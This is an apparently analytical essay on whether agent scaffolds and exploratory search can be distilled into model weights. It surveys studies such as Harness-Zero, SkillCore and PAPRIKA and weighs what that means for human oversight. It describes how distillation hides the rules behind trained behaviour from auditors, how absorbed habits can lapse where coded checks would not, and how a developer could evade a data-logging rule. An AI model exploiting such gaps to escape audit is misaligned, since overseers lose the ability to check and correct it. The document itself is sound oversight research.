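None of these studies compared a frontier model with a version from before its agent training, with every request for exploration removed and the loop's messages made neutral. We therefore can't tell whether Opus 4.7 explored the island because it imitates curious people or because agent training rewarded exploration. The main obstacle to this comparison is that developers rarely release the earlier versions. Money is a smaller obstacle, since all the runs in the island study cost about $8,000 in total.

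## How is exploration moved into the weights, and what do developers gain?

A developer whose agent works well in a scaffold can train the model to behave the same way without it. This is distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the behaviour of another model or a scaffolded system. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by where the knowledge ends up: the model's weights, reusable files such as notes and tools, or the harness.

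Most experiments of this kind use tasks with a clear end, such as editing a spreadsheet. They measure how much of a scaffold's effect a model can reproduce without the scaffold, which is indirect evidence about open-ended search.

### Distilling a whole scaffold

The most complete attempt so far comes from Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*. Their student is Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and they want it to work well in a bare harness with a short fixed prompt and a single tool for running commands. The method has five steps:

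1. Another model, Kimi K3, builds a specialised harness for each kind of task. Over three rounds it reads the logs of failed attempts and adds tools, written skills, notes and coded checks.
2. Ye and colleagues turn this harness into a private handbook for a reviewer.
3. The student attempts training tasks in the bare harness. Before each response takes effect, the reviewer (GPT-5.6 Sol) either passes it or replaces it with a corrected one. The reviewer sees only what the student sees, plus the handbook.
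4. The accepted response runs, and its result goes into the student's record. Rejected drafts and the reviewer's comments stay out of the record.
5. The student trains on the accepted responses. It then runs in the bare harness with no handbook and no reviewer.

The training objective in step 5 is to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log p(accepted response | what the student could see)

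The sum covers every turn of every record kept for training. If the student gives a corrected response a probability of 0.01, that turn adds about 4.6 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts the contribution to about 0.7. Real responses are long, so their probabilities are far smaller, but the arithmetic is the same for each word. The formula doesn't include the handbook, so the student learns to do what the harness would have made it do, given only the task and its own earlier steps.

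The reviewer's instructions require each replacement to read like the student's own first-person thinking, with no mention of the reviewer or the handbook. A filter then drops any record that contains a handbook file path. This makes technical sense because the finished student will have no handbook to refer to. But someone who audits the training data will see a model that seems to decide for itself to check its work, with no trace of the rule behind that decision.

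On chemistry tasks, training on reviewed records raised the student's success rate from 12% to 30%. Simpler methods did much worse. Training the student on GPT-5.6 Sol's own successful and failed attempts left it at 12%. Training it on attempts that GPT-5.6 Sol made with the specialised harness lowered its success rate to 3%, because the student kept calling tools that the bare harness didn't have. So a model trained on the raw logs of a scaffolded agent, such as Voyager's, might learn less from them than one would fear.

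The table gives success rates in percent. AppWorld again covers everyday jobs, and the chemistry tasks ask which ingredients could produce a given molecule.

| Setting | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, bare harness | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| Untrained, specialised harness | 39.0 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 41.7 |
| Distilled, one model per domain, bare harness | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 | 44.3 |
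| Distilled, one model for all domains, bare harness | 47.0 | 39.3 | 21.0 | 35.8 |

Ye and colleagues emphasise that the distilled models' 44.3% beats the 41.7% the student reached with the harness. That small lead comes from five more spreadsheet tasks out of 100 and six more AppWorld scenarios out of 56, partly offset by eight fewer chemistry tasks out of 100, so it is safer to say that the distilled models roughly match the harness they replaced. The rise from 23.3% is much too large to be luck, and two more training runs on spreadsheets gave 43.0% and 49.0%.

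The researchers also checked which behaviours had moved into the weights. They identified 28 behaviours that, on at least ten tasks each, the untrained student showed with the specialised harness but not without it. The distilled models showed these behaviours on 82.3% of the relevant tasks on average. The lowest rate was 40%, for fetching every page of a long list, and several behaviours reached 100%.

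This is effectively a removal test on habits, and most of them persisted. However, few are exploratory. The closest are inspecting a workbook before editing it (32 of 32 tasks) and listing at least three candidate answers before choosing one (59 of 88). None of the habits makes an agent set itself new tasks. Harness-Zero is therefore good evidence that habits imposed by a scaffold can move into the weights, but weaker evidence that a drive to explore can.

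### From a rule in code to a habit

One of the 28 behaviours started as a hard limit. Many of the spreadsheet tasks come with a few cells already filled in as examples, and a common mistake is to overwrite them. The specialised harness has code to prevent this. When the student tries to finish, the code compares the original workbook with the edited one. If an example cell has changed, it rejects the attempt to finish, lists the damaged cells and tells the student to restore them.

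The reviewer can't run that comparison because it has no access to the student's files. Its version of the rule instead checks the record for evidence that the student ran the comparison. If it finds none, the reviewer receives a private warning and replaces the student's final answer with a command that writes and runs a short comparison script. The script prints either a pass or a list of the changed cells, and the student reads the output on its next turn.

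Training on such records makes the student more likely to protect the example cells unprompted. On 26 test tasks, the untrained student protected them only with the harness attached. After distillation, the student protected them without the harness on 24 of those tasks.

Ye and colleagues describe the same path for code that blocks risky actions. The code becomes a warning to the reviewer and then part of the training data. Enforcement weakens at each step. The original code ran at every attempt to finish, whatever the student wrote. The reviewer could misjudge a warning and could make at most five replacements per task. The trained student has only the habit, so nothing stops it from submitting the workbook even after it runs the comparison and sees that it has damaged three cells.

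That may be a fair trade for spreadsheets, but it would be a bad one for a rule against deleting customer data. Suppose a habit holds with probability 24/26 on each task, independently of the others. The chance that it lapses at least once in ten tasks is

1 − (24/26)¹⁰ ≈ 55%

Even a small change to the rule, such as letting the student correct an obviously wrong example cell, now requires new records and another round of training.

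However, developers don't have to delete the check. Most of the specialised harness's cost comes from its long prompts and tool descriptions, and a comparison that runs once at the end adds little. Distilling the habits while keeping the hard limits in code looks like the obvious compromise, and the code would still catch the lapses. The experiments don't test that combination, so its cost is unknown.

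### Absorbing written skills

A written skill is a short text explaining how to do one kind of task, which an agent loads into its prompt when needed. *SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such texts as temporary help during training. For each training task, Qwen3-8B makes four attempts without help, and a program marks each one as a success or a failure. The same model then reads the attempts and writes four candidate skills. The training program scores the candidates and adds the best one to the prompt for four more attempts, or adds none if no score is positive. All eight attempts count towards training.

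Testing each candidate by letting the agent try it would be slow, so the score reuses the attempts already on record. Let d be the change in the average log-probability of the words in a recorded attempt when the skill is added to the prompt. If the record holds both successes and failures,

score = ½ × (average d over successes) − ½ × (average d over failures)

A good skill makes the model more likely to repeat what worked and less likely to repeat what didn't. For example, a skill that raises the average by 0.05 on successful attempts and lowers it by 0.07 on failed ones scores 0.025 + 0.035 = 0.06, so the program uses it.

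Zhong and colleagues then removed all the skill texts and tested the model on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). Skill1 and Evolving-RL are competing methods that also learn skills from the model's own experience.

| Training method | Skill text during the test | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | None | 85.6% | 36.5% |
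| Skill1 | Present | 91.8% | 36.4% |
| Evolving-RL | Present | 74.8% | 41.8% |
| Evolving-RL | Withdrawn | 77.0% | 27.7% |
| SkillScaffold | Withdrawn | 94.8% | 45.1% |

The two Evolving-RL rows show how much the training method matters. Without its skills, the Evolving-RL model lost a third of its successes on WebShop and none on ALFWorld. SkillScaffold did best on both with no skill text, although the skills account for only part of this result. A version that learned to write skills but never put them into the prompt scored 90.3% and 41.5%, so using the skills added about four points.

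Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, do something similar with notes on past experience, and they aim the training more directly at the notes' effect. Half of the attempts at a task include a note in the prompt and half don't. If the half with the note did better, training pulls the model's word choices without the note towards its choices with the note. For each word the penalty is

Σ p(without note) × log [p(without note) / p(with note)]

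summed over all possible next words. Suppose there are two options, and the model gives them 50% each without the note but 90% and 10% with it. The penalty is then about 0.51, and it falls to zero only when the note makes no difference.

When Xie and colleagues withheld the notes after training, their model kept 96.0% of its performance. SkillRL, a method without this step, kept 82.9%. These figures are the retained share from a removal test, measured for success instead of exploration. At 96%, deleting the notes changes performance very little, so the removal claim fails for whatever the notes taught.

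EDGE also deletes notes that have stopped helping, and after about 100 training steps its collection began to shrink. An auditor who opened the file late in training would find fewer notes, even though the model was doing more of what they had recommended. This mismatch is harmless if the notes are about heating food in a simulated kitchen. But if they were instructions to keep looking for new things to try, a nearly empty file would falsely reassure the auditor.

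Companies have a practical reason to train skills into a model's weights, because users rarely load them. Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCore*, collected 3.35 million records of real agent use and found that the agent successfully loaded a skill and then acted in only 3.2% of them. From these they selected records in which the agent had followed a generally useful skill, such as a code-review procedure. Claude Opus 4.8 removed the loading step, the skill's text and later references to it, but kept the agent's actions. About 10,000 edited records passed all the checks, and they give a model examples of agents following procedures whose text is not included.

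SkillCore reports average grades, not success rates. A judge model graded short continuations of recorded tasks from 1 to 5, with no skill text available. The headline gains in average grade, 54.4% for Qwen3-8B and 24.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, come from models trained only on edited records. In the main experiment, this training also made the models mostly stop loading skills they still needed, such as instructions for a private company system. Qwen3-8B's rate of loading them fell from 50.0% to 13.2%, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 65.4% to 7.0%. Mixing in some unedited records brought the rates back to 52.6% and 65.8%, but reduced the gains in grade to 42.8% and 7.3%.

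The side effect matters for the claim that people can edit what drives an agent. If a model has absorbed a skill and no longer opens the file, people can still read it, and it might still describe what the agent does, but editing it won't change the agent's behaviour. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would be easy to do by reversing one instruction in an absorbed skill and counting how often the model follows the new version.

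### Training a model to explore

Developers can also skip the scaffold and reward exploration itself. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PAPRIKA, which does this with ten groups of text games and puzzles, including twenty questions, Wordle, Minesweeper and a murder mystery. In each one the model has to gather information before it can succeed, and a good strategy for one game doesn't carry over unchanged to the next.

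The model first makes many varied attempts at a task. The training program pairs the best attempt, meaning the one that succeeded in the fewest turns, with a randomly chosen worse one. Let W be the log of how much more likely the better attempt has become since training began, and L the same quantity for the worse attempt. Training then tries to raise

log σ(β × (W − L))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. At the start W and L are both zero and σ gives 0.5. The value rises as the model comes to favour the better attempt. Tajwar and colleagues add a second term that directly raises the probability of the better attempt, since training on pairs alone can make both attempts less likely.

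Generating attempts takes more compute than training on them, so PAPRIKA also selects which tasks the model practises. It estimates a task's learning potential by dividing the standard deviation of the model's scores on it by their average. With scores of 0 or 1, a task the model solves 90% of the time has a potential of 0.33, one it solves half the time has 1, and one it solves 10% of the time has 3. Practice therefore shifts towards tasks that the model can solve but usually doesn't.

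Tajwar and colleagues report that the trained models did better on groups of tasks they had never seen, without further training. If so, the models learned a general way of looking for information, which they keep when placed in a new scaffold. The exploration they were trained on still isn't open-ended, because every game has a goal and a turn limit, and the reward favours stopping early. This training probably makes a model better at exploring when a task calls for it, but that doesn't mean the model will explore when no task does.

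Curiosity bonuses for language models are weaker evidence still. The bonus in Dai and colleagues' CDE depends on how surprising an answer is to the model that produced it. Surprise B is the average of −log p over the words of the answer, and the reward becomes

new reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

The term r is the ordinary reward for a right or wrong answer, and ω, κ and α are settings. The cap |r|/κ keeps the model from getting more reward for strangeness than for being right. In an example with ω = 0.5, κ = 3 and α = 1, r is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The average word probability is 0.8 for a familiar answer and 0.5 for a surprising one.

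| | Familiar answer | Surprising answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Wrong | −0.89 | −0.83 |

Training rewards the model most for correct but unusual responses and penalizes it most for confident errors. Dai and colleagues describe a second bonus, based on how much several estimates of the expected reward disagree. They report a gain of about three points on AIME, a mathematics competition.

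This exploration happens during training and keeps the model from settling too early on one way of reasoning. The weight ω normally shrinks as training goes on, so the model ends by exploiting what it found. The trained model answers more questions correctly but may be no more inclined to explore than one trained without the bonus. A curiosity term in the training code is a reason to run a removal test, but it doesn't predict the result.

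### Searching with a frozen model and with one that learns

AlphaEvolve, presented by Google DeepMind in 2025, is a well-known example of search using a frozen model. It keeps a database of programs, prompts Gemini models to improve some of them, and scores the results automatically. Because the models' weights don't change, everything the search finds stays in the database.

*ThetaEvolve* (2025) keeps this kind of loop and also trains the model by reinforcement learning while the search runs. Across two models and four open mathematical problems, the search did better with this training than with a frozen model. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which trains on a single problem to find one excellent solution. It set new records on most of the problems it attempted, using an open model and a few hundred dollars of computing per problem. Comparing those records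 with AlphaEvolve's doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the two systems used different models.

A web agent offers a cleaner comparison with more detail. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, built an agent that turns successful sessions on websites into small reusable programs, lets new programs call old ones, and periodically merges duplicates. After each round it also trains the model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on its successful sessions. They varied the parts separately on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites:

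| Version | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|
| Skill library and training | 42.7% |
| Skill library, frozen model | 34.7% |
| Training, no skill library | 30.4% |

Training an agent that already has the library adds eight points, a large gain, but including the library in training adds even more. A developer who had to choose between training and the readable library would do better here with the library. The researchers explain that without a library, the agent solves fewer hard tasks, so it has less to learn from. Their agent keeps using the library after training, and people can still read its roughly 180 programs.

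Training in this set-up also lowered the model's scores by up to 1.2 points on some tasks it could originally solve. He et al. warn that any bias in the programs, such as always choosing a certain payment method, gets stronger with each round of training, and they recommend auditing the library at every round. Someone who finds a bad program before the next round can simply delete it, but deleting it after the model has trained on it doesn't remove the habit.

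### Weights that can be taken off again

Some trained behaviour is easier to remove than the phrase "in the weights" suggests. Harness-Zero and SCAFFOLD both train with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a layer with weights W, the model uses

W + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices. A layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 32, the size Harness-Zero uses, needs only 2 × 4,096 × 32 ≈ 262,000 numbers for it, or 1.6% as many. Anyone who deletes B and A gets the original model back exactly, as long as nobody has merged them into W and thrown the original away.

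In He and colleagues' experiment, removable adapters performed almost as well as training all the weights, scoring 42.7% on WebArena compared with 42.9%. This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that developers can get the gains of training and still be able to undo it.

Developers can delete an adapter but can't read what it does, and deleting it removes everything it learned, including useful habits like protecting the example cells. Separate adapters for separate jobs would help somewhat. Liu and colleagues mention a system called LatentSkill that turns each written skill into its own adapter, which the agent loads when needed. A developer could then remove one skill at a time, though still without being able to read what it does. Deleting an adapter also doesn't remove any tendency to explore that the original model already had.

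TTT-Discover suggests another middle case. Training on a single problem produces a solution, such as a faster program, that people can test without trusting the model that found it. They can then discard the trained weights, along with any search habits the model acquired. But developers have a reason to keep the weights, because the trained models in the ThetaEvolve experiments also made faster progress on problems they hadn't trained on.

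### What the savings are worth

Harness-Zero gives enough detail to work out a bill. With the specialised harness attached, an average spreadsheet task used 516,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of input and 17,400 of output. The distilled model used 222,100 and 9,800. Assume a price of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. A task then costs $0.516 + $0.087 = $0.603 with the harness, and $0.222 + $0.049 = $0.271 without it. For 100,000 tasks of each kind:

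| Tasks | With specialised harness | Distilled model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | $60,300 | $27,110 | $33,190 (55%) |
| AppWorld | $36,480 | $26,700 | $9,780 (27%) |
| Chemistry | $16,560 | $2,690 | $13,870 (84%) |

The prices are illustrative, and a model this small may well cost less to run. Halving both prices would halve every dollar figure. The savings are mostly in input, much of which is the same skill text and tool descriptions resent at every step. Many providers charge less for repeated input, so the percentage saved in money could be well below the 27% to 86% reduction in tokens that Ye and colleagues report.

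These savings have to be weighed against the upfront cost of distillation. Ye and colleagues collected 1,641 reviewed attempts, with an extra call to a much larger model at every step. On the chemistry tasks, reviewing made an attempt take about 2.4 times as long. If building the harness, collecting the records and training cost $10,000 for one kind of task, the savings would cover that after about 30,000 tasks with the spreadsheet model and about 102,000 with the AppWorld model. The developer has to pay much of that cost again whenever the desired behaviour changes. Distillation therefore makes the most financial sense for stable procedures that are used constantly.

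Distillation clearly improves the performance of small models. All the measurements here used models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, except TTT-Discover's, which used one with 120 billion. Frontier models may have less to gain. The specialised harness that raised Qwen3.5-9B's spreadsheet score from 31% to 39% raised GPT-5.6 Sol's only from 83% to 84%, and it slightly lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on AppWorld. But it raised that model's chemistry score from 50% to 66%, so a specialised harness can still contain something a strong model lacks.

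Developers probably want generality most, since one model that behaves well everywhere would spare them from building and choosing among many harnesses. There is some evidence that training can provide it. In He and colleagues' experiment, training added 9.5 points on kinds of websites the agent had never practised on, slightly more than the eight points it added on WebArena. The smaller SkillCore model improved about as much on skills missing from its training data as on the rest. But in the most direct test, where Ye and colleagues trained a single model on all three kinds of task, it averaged 35.8%, well above the untrained model but below both the three separate models and the harness they were meant to replace. The researchers expect more data and a better mixture of tasks to close the gap. For now, a developer who wants the full gains in all three domains has to keep three sets of weights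 and decide which one to load, and that decision is still made in ordinary code.

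## What gives developers reason to leave the search outside the model?

Training a scaffold's work into the weights fits a pattern that *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) traces through 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps for a while, until a more general method that uses more computation does better. Many chess researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in Go about 20 years after chess.

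Applied to agents, the lesson suggests that training a whole system end to end will eventually beat any scaffold people design. A developer who keeps an agent's search in readable code would then fall behind competitors who don't.

However, Sutton names two methods that keep improving with more computation, search and learning, and an outer loop is a form of search. He wants researchers to build in only general methods for making discoveries, not what people have already discovered. By that standard, the weak part of a scaffold is its detailed advice. In Voyager, for example, the handwritten task list performed worse than GPT-4's own proposals. The endless loop around those proposals is much closer to what Sutton recommends.

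### Can a readable scaffold use more computation?

In *On the future of language models*, Cotton-Barratt considered two ways the bitter lesson could undo transparency. Scaffolds might become incomprehensible as developers spend more computation on optimising them, and the parts of an agent might drop ordinary language for something more efficient. He had several replies:

- Transparent scaffolds can use more computation too. Language models could propose designs that people can follow, and a program could search among those. He thought this might even be faster than searching all possible designs, because the knowledge stored in language would point towards plausible ones.
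- Researchers could insist on transparency during the search and accept some loss of efficiency.
- Translation tools could keep messages between machines readable. If systems eventually think in ways that no person can follow, slightly weaker systems could audit them, and still weaker ones could audit those, down to a level that people understand.

The evidence supports the first reply, at least its claim that computation can improve a scaffold. In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026), the model and its tools stay fixed and only the harness code changes. One set of tasks provides the experience used to revise the code, a second determines which versions to keep, and a third is used only for the final report. *CoTrace* (2026) cites work in which optimising the harness around small frozen models recovered a large fraction of frontier performance.

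It is less clear whether the result stays readable. The agents that AIDE² evolved were hard to interpret, which suggests that evolved agents won't stay readable unless the search rewards readability. This doesn't refute Cotton-Barratt's second reply, because AIDE²'s selection rule rewarded only grades. It is unknown how much rewarding readability would reduce performance. The translation tools and the chain of auditors are still proposals.

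### Strong models need less structure

Cotton-Barratt also thought it implausible, at least in the short term, that a trivial scaffold would do about as well as any other, but this has now happened on one kind of task. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested agents on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle, in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. Every system had the same model, hardware and 24-hour limit.

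They first compared four rules for choosing which earlier solution, if any, to build on. One rule picked the latest solution, one picked the best, one balanced a solution's score against how often it had already been visited, and one started afresh each time. With the open-weight model GLM 5.2, no rule was significantly better than another. They then dropped the rules and let the model work in one long session, a setup they call Malena. The model decides what to try, and the scaffold briefly prompts it to continue whenever it stops. Malena won medals more often than any of the four rules. Its medal rate across 30 competitions was 62.5%, compared with 47.1% for the best published harness they tested with GLM 5.2.

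Adding structure sometimes lowered performance. On a smaller set of tasks, Malena's medal rate fell from 55.7% to 33.3% when three copies worked in parallel and could message each other. Access to files and a command line was the only addition that clearly helped, and it gives the model more resources but doesn't direct its search.

This weakens the safety argument. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents with a formula that anyone can work out by hand, and Malena has no such formula. People can still read the commands that Malena runs and the files it writes, but no code determines what it tries next. A developer who cares only about performance would have little reason to add such code.

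The Darwin Gödel Machine did benefit from its archive and rule, but it used an older model and searched over agents instead of solutions. Model strength probably explains part of the difference. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, Brilliantov and colleagues found that one elaborate harness scored higher on average than Malena, although the confidence intervals for medals overlapped.

External code can also do worse than a prompt on tasks with a fixed procedure. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (2026) compares a frontier model that has the whole procedure in its prompt with the same model under external code that feeds it one step at a time. The model failed in 9% to 24% of conversations with the external code, depending on the task, compared with 0.5% to 11.5% with the prompt alone. People can still read the procedure when it is in the prompt, but the model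 might not follow it, whereas external code runs whatever the model does.

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, has the best evidence on the other side. He ran a general agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol. An agent with a scaffold designed for these games did better, even with the stronger model. That scaffold contained no extra facts about the games, only ways of organising the work.

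Rodionov then moved one decision, when to reset a game, from the general agent to a script. The agent already had guidance on this, but the change still recovered roughly 34% to 60% of the gap. In a separate comparison, he told the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. The controller then reminded it of its goal and resumed the conversation, which raised average ARC-AGI-3 scores by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points. The agent also used more tokens, and he can't tell how much of the gain came from better organisation and how much from extra computation. Still, a strong model can evidently be given a procedure and fail to follow it reliably.

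Training doesn't reliably improve performance either. *RSIGym* (2026) describes AI agents that could improve a system by changing its harness, its weights or both. Heavier training didn't consistently help, though in one run it raised a score from 0.344 to 0.600 under the same harness. The agents still turned to training quickly, with GPT agents starting after a median of 11 minutes and the other agents after 29.

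### A search that a single answer can't contain

Developers also have a mathematical reason to keep a loop outside the model. Cotton-Barratt gave an informal version of the argument. A model does limited computation for each token, so even a very strong one would usually fail to immediately give the remainder of a 352-digit number divided by a 219-digit one. A scaffold doesn't have this limit, because in principle it could contain any conventional program.

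*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) turns this into a theorem about finding paths in a graph. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with one-way connections, called edges. Suppose the nodes are A to E and the edges are A→B, A→C, C→D and D→E. The task is to decide whether a path leads from A to E.

The model has the trivial job of determining, given two nodes, whether there is an edge from the first to the second. The loop keeps a list of visited nodes and a frontier of those reached in the latest round. In each round, it queries the model about every possible edge from the frontier to an unvisited node.

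| Round | Frontier | Questions to the model | Edges found | Visited afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A→B, A→C, A→D, A→E | A→B, A→C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C | B→D, B→E, C→D, C→E | C→D | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | D | D→E | D→E | A, B, C, D, E |

After round 3 no unvisited nodes remain, so the frontier empties and the loop stops. E is on the visited list, so the loop returns yes after nine questions. Without the edge D→E, the same nine questions would turn up nothing new in round 3, and the loop would return no. For N nodes the loop needs at most N² questions, and its lists take only a few bits per node.

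A distilled model would have to read the whole graph and answer without the loop. If a widely believed assumption holds, the theorem shows that no model with a fixed number of layers can do this correctly for every graph, however large, when it answers immediately or after brief written reasoning.

That assumption, written NL ⊄ TC⁰, is that some problems in the class NL are outside the class TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, however large the input, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's size. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer, the usual design for language models, can do no more than such a circuit in one pass. NL contains the problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. Path-finding is one of them, because the machine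 can guess the next node and remember only where it is and how many steps it has taken. Every other problem in NL translates into path-finding, so if TC⁰ circuits could solve path-finding, they could solve everything in NL. The assumption therefore implies that they can't solve path-finding.

Short reasoning adds no real power, because a shallow circuit could check all the possible texts in parallel. "Short" here means a length proportional to the logarithm of the input's size. A graph with 1,000 nodes takes about a million bits to write down, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible texts of that length. The argument fails for long reasoning, because the number of possible texts grows too fast.

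The theorem concerns graphs of all sizes taken together, so it doesn't rule out a model solving small ones by itself. There are only about a million graphs with five nodes, and a model could memorise the answer for each. In the theorem, the loop also does the difficult part of the work, since the model only looks things up.

### Students of the same size fell short

Gai and colleagues ran experiments to look for the same gap. They ran a model inside a scaffold, trained a student model on the transcripts, and tested the student without the scaffold.

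With the language model Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics, the scaffold was a tree of attempts. In the largest tree, the model made 64 first attempts and combined them in groups of four into 16 new solutions, then four, then one, for a total of 85 calls. A single attempt by the original model succeeds about 31% of the time, and the largest tree reached 43.6%. Student models of the same size levelled off near 36%, which is roughly two fifths of the scaffold's gain, and training on the deepest trees made them much worse.

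Changing more of the student's weights made little difference, but moving from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters closed the gap. That fits the theory, but a 4B model is probably better at mathematics to begin with, so it might have caught up without learning to represent the search any better.

The smaller experiments are more convincing because Gai and colleagues trained every model from scratch. In one of them, a transformer with 0.68 million parameters solved about 99% of box-pushing puzzles with the help of A\*, a standard search algorithm. Students of the same size scored far lower, however much data or training they got. Larger students narrowed the gap from 65 percentage points to 13, but none closed it. When the scaffold used a different search method on the same puzzles, the largest students outperformed it.

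Simple scaffolds were easier to train into a model. One scaffold for writing nested brackets deleted the last four symbols whenever a checker found a mistake. With a perfect checker, it produced valid sequences 99.6% of the time, compared with 96.6% for a student model that had learned to delete its own mistakes. When bracket types appeared at unfamiliar frequencies, the scaffold reached 87.3% and no student exceeded 68%.

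Longer reasoning also closed the gap, but only when the model wrote out nearly every step. On 20-step arithmetic problems, a small model matched its scaffold after learning to write out 19 or 20 steps, but accuracy dropped sharply at 18.

### Why distillation works anyway

The theorem doesn't apply to the distilled 9B model in Harness-Zero, which roughly matched the harness it replaced. That model still runs commands in a minimal loop, often over many turns, and uses its own record as memory. The harness also supplied mostly habits and checks, which are easier to learn than a search that needs more memory as the problem grows.

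The same is true of *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026), which trained flowcharts for customer conversations, with up to 55 steps, into models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. On insurance claims, the 8B model achieved 92% to 98% of the quality of a frontier model with the whole flowchart in its prompt. The model has to keep track of its place in a fixed chart, which it can tell from the conversation so far.

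So the barrier applies to students that are no larger than the original model and reason only briefly. Developers keep building larger models and letting them reason for longer, so the barrier probably delays absorption rather than prevents it. Very large searches may take the longest to absorb because their transcripts can be too long to train on. For QED-Nano, a 4B model that writes mathematical proofs, Gai and colleagues found a clear benefit only from a tree of 40 calls. Its transcript ran to about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times the model's context window, so nobody could train the model on all of it.

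An open-ended search has an archive that keeps growing, so it should be among the hardest things for a model to absorb completely. That is a good reason to keep the archive and a loop outside the model, but not a reason to keep the drive there. Malena's loop does little more than prompt the model to continue, and its files hold whatever the model saves. That arrangement would satisfy the theorem, even though the model selects what to try.

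### Swapping models, editing and customising

Developers can keep a scaffold when they replace the model inside it. Rodionov used the same code and prompts with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol, and the instruction to stop and report helped both on ARC-AGI-3. A developer who trains the behaviour into a model has to repeat the training for the next one. But a scaffold that still works may not be the best one for the new model. *CoTrace* cites an argument that harnesses are inherently specific to a model, and Ye and colleagues also say that the best harness varies with the model.

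Developers can also edit a scaffold and use the new version at once, whereas a model trained to follow a flowchart has to be retrained when the flowchart changes. Dennis and colleagues generate new conversations from the changed flowchart, retrain the model and run a quick check. They estimate that this takes 30 to 50 minutes with eight high-end graphics processors, or three to four hours with one. A training run costs $50 to $80 in total, but the trained model is 128 to 462 times cheaper per conversation than the frontier model with the flowchart in its prompt. They calculate that training pays for itself within 500 conversations. That holds at the low end of their cost estimate, but at $80 their agent for Zoom support would need about 780. A busy support line would reach either number quickly.

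The speed advantage of scaffolds is therefore smaller than many developers assume, but retraining also needs more checking. Editing one step of a flowchart in code leaves the other steps unchanged. Retraining can change anything the model does, and the quick check covers only 50 conversations. If the new model makes a serious mistake in 2% of conversations, the chance that the check misses it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Dennis and colleagues also updated all the weights, because they had found that small removable adapters didn't learn procedures well. Adapters worked better on web tasks in a study by He and colleagues, so this may depend on the task.

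The flowchart is still readable after training. A compiler reliably produces a program that does what its source code specifies, but training doesn't guarantee that the model will do what the flowchart specifies. An auditor who reads the flowchart therefore learns what the developer wanted the model to do, but not necessarily what it does.

Scaffolds have their clearest advantage in fitting agents to individual customers. A company with 100 customers can serve them all from one model and give each its own prompts, tools and limits. If it trained a separate 8B model for each customer, it would have to store 100 sets of weights at about 16 gigabytes each, and retest them all whenever it changed the underlying model. But some customers have a reason to prefer training. Dennis and colleagues point out that putting a procedure in a prompt exposes company secrets to the model's provider, which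 a company can avoid by running a small trained model on its own machines.

Most of these advantages apply to prompts and tools in general, so they give developers a reason to keep some scaffold, but not necessarily one that contains the search.

### A rule against training on scaffold records

If market incentives don't lead developers to keep the search outside the model, a rule might. Cotton-Barratt's norms depend on what developers reward in training, which outsiders can rarely see. A rule about data, under which developers agree not to train models on the records of scaffolded agents, looks easier to enforce.

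Taken literally, the rule is far too broad, because nearly every agent runs in some scaffold. It would ban most training on agents' work, including spreadsheet tasks and travel bookings. A narrower version could cover only records of runs in which the code or prompt contained instructions for the agent to set its own tasks or seek novelty. That would exclude Voyager's logs but still allow training on spreadsheet work. It would also ban some useful safety training, such as using examples from these runs to teach a model to refuse dangerous tasks.

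The narrow rule would also miss other routes to the same result. PAPRIKA rewards a model for gathering information in puzzles and doesn't need an open-ended scaffold. Malena's records are a harder case, because its prompts set a task and leave the search to the model. A rule that covered both would have to restrict rewards as well as data, which would again raise the problem of finding out what developers reward.

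One way for an auditor to check compliance is to read the training data. But methods such as Harness-Zero and SkillCore leave the scaffold's instructions out of the training records, so the auditor would also need a log, kept from the start, of which system produced each record and with what prompts. A developer who wanted to cheat could leave records out of that log.

The other way is to run a removal test on the model before and after training. If the model explores more afterwards without being asked, something in the training caused the change. The test can't show whether forbidden records were responsible, so its result is more useful as a reason to investigate than as proof.

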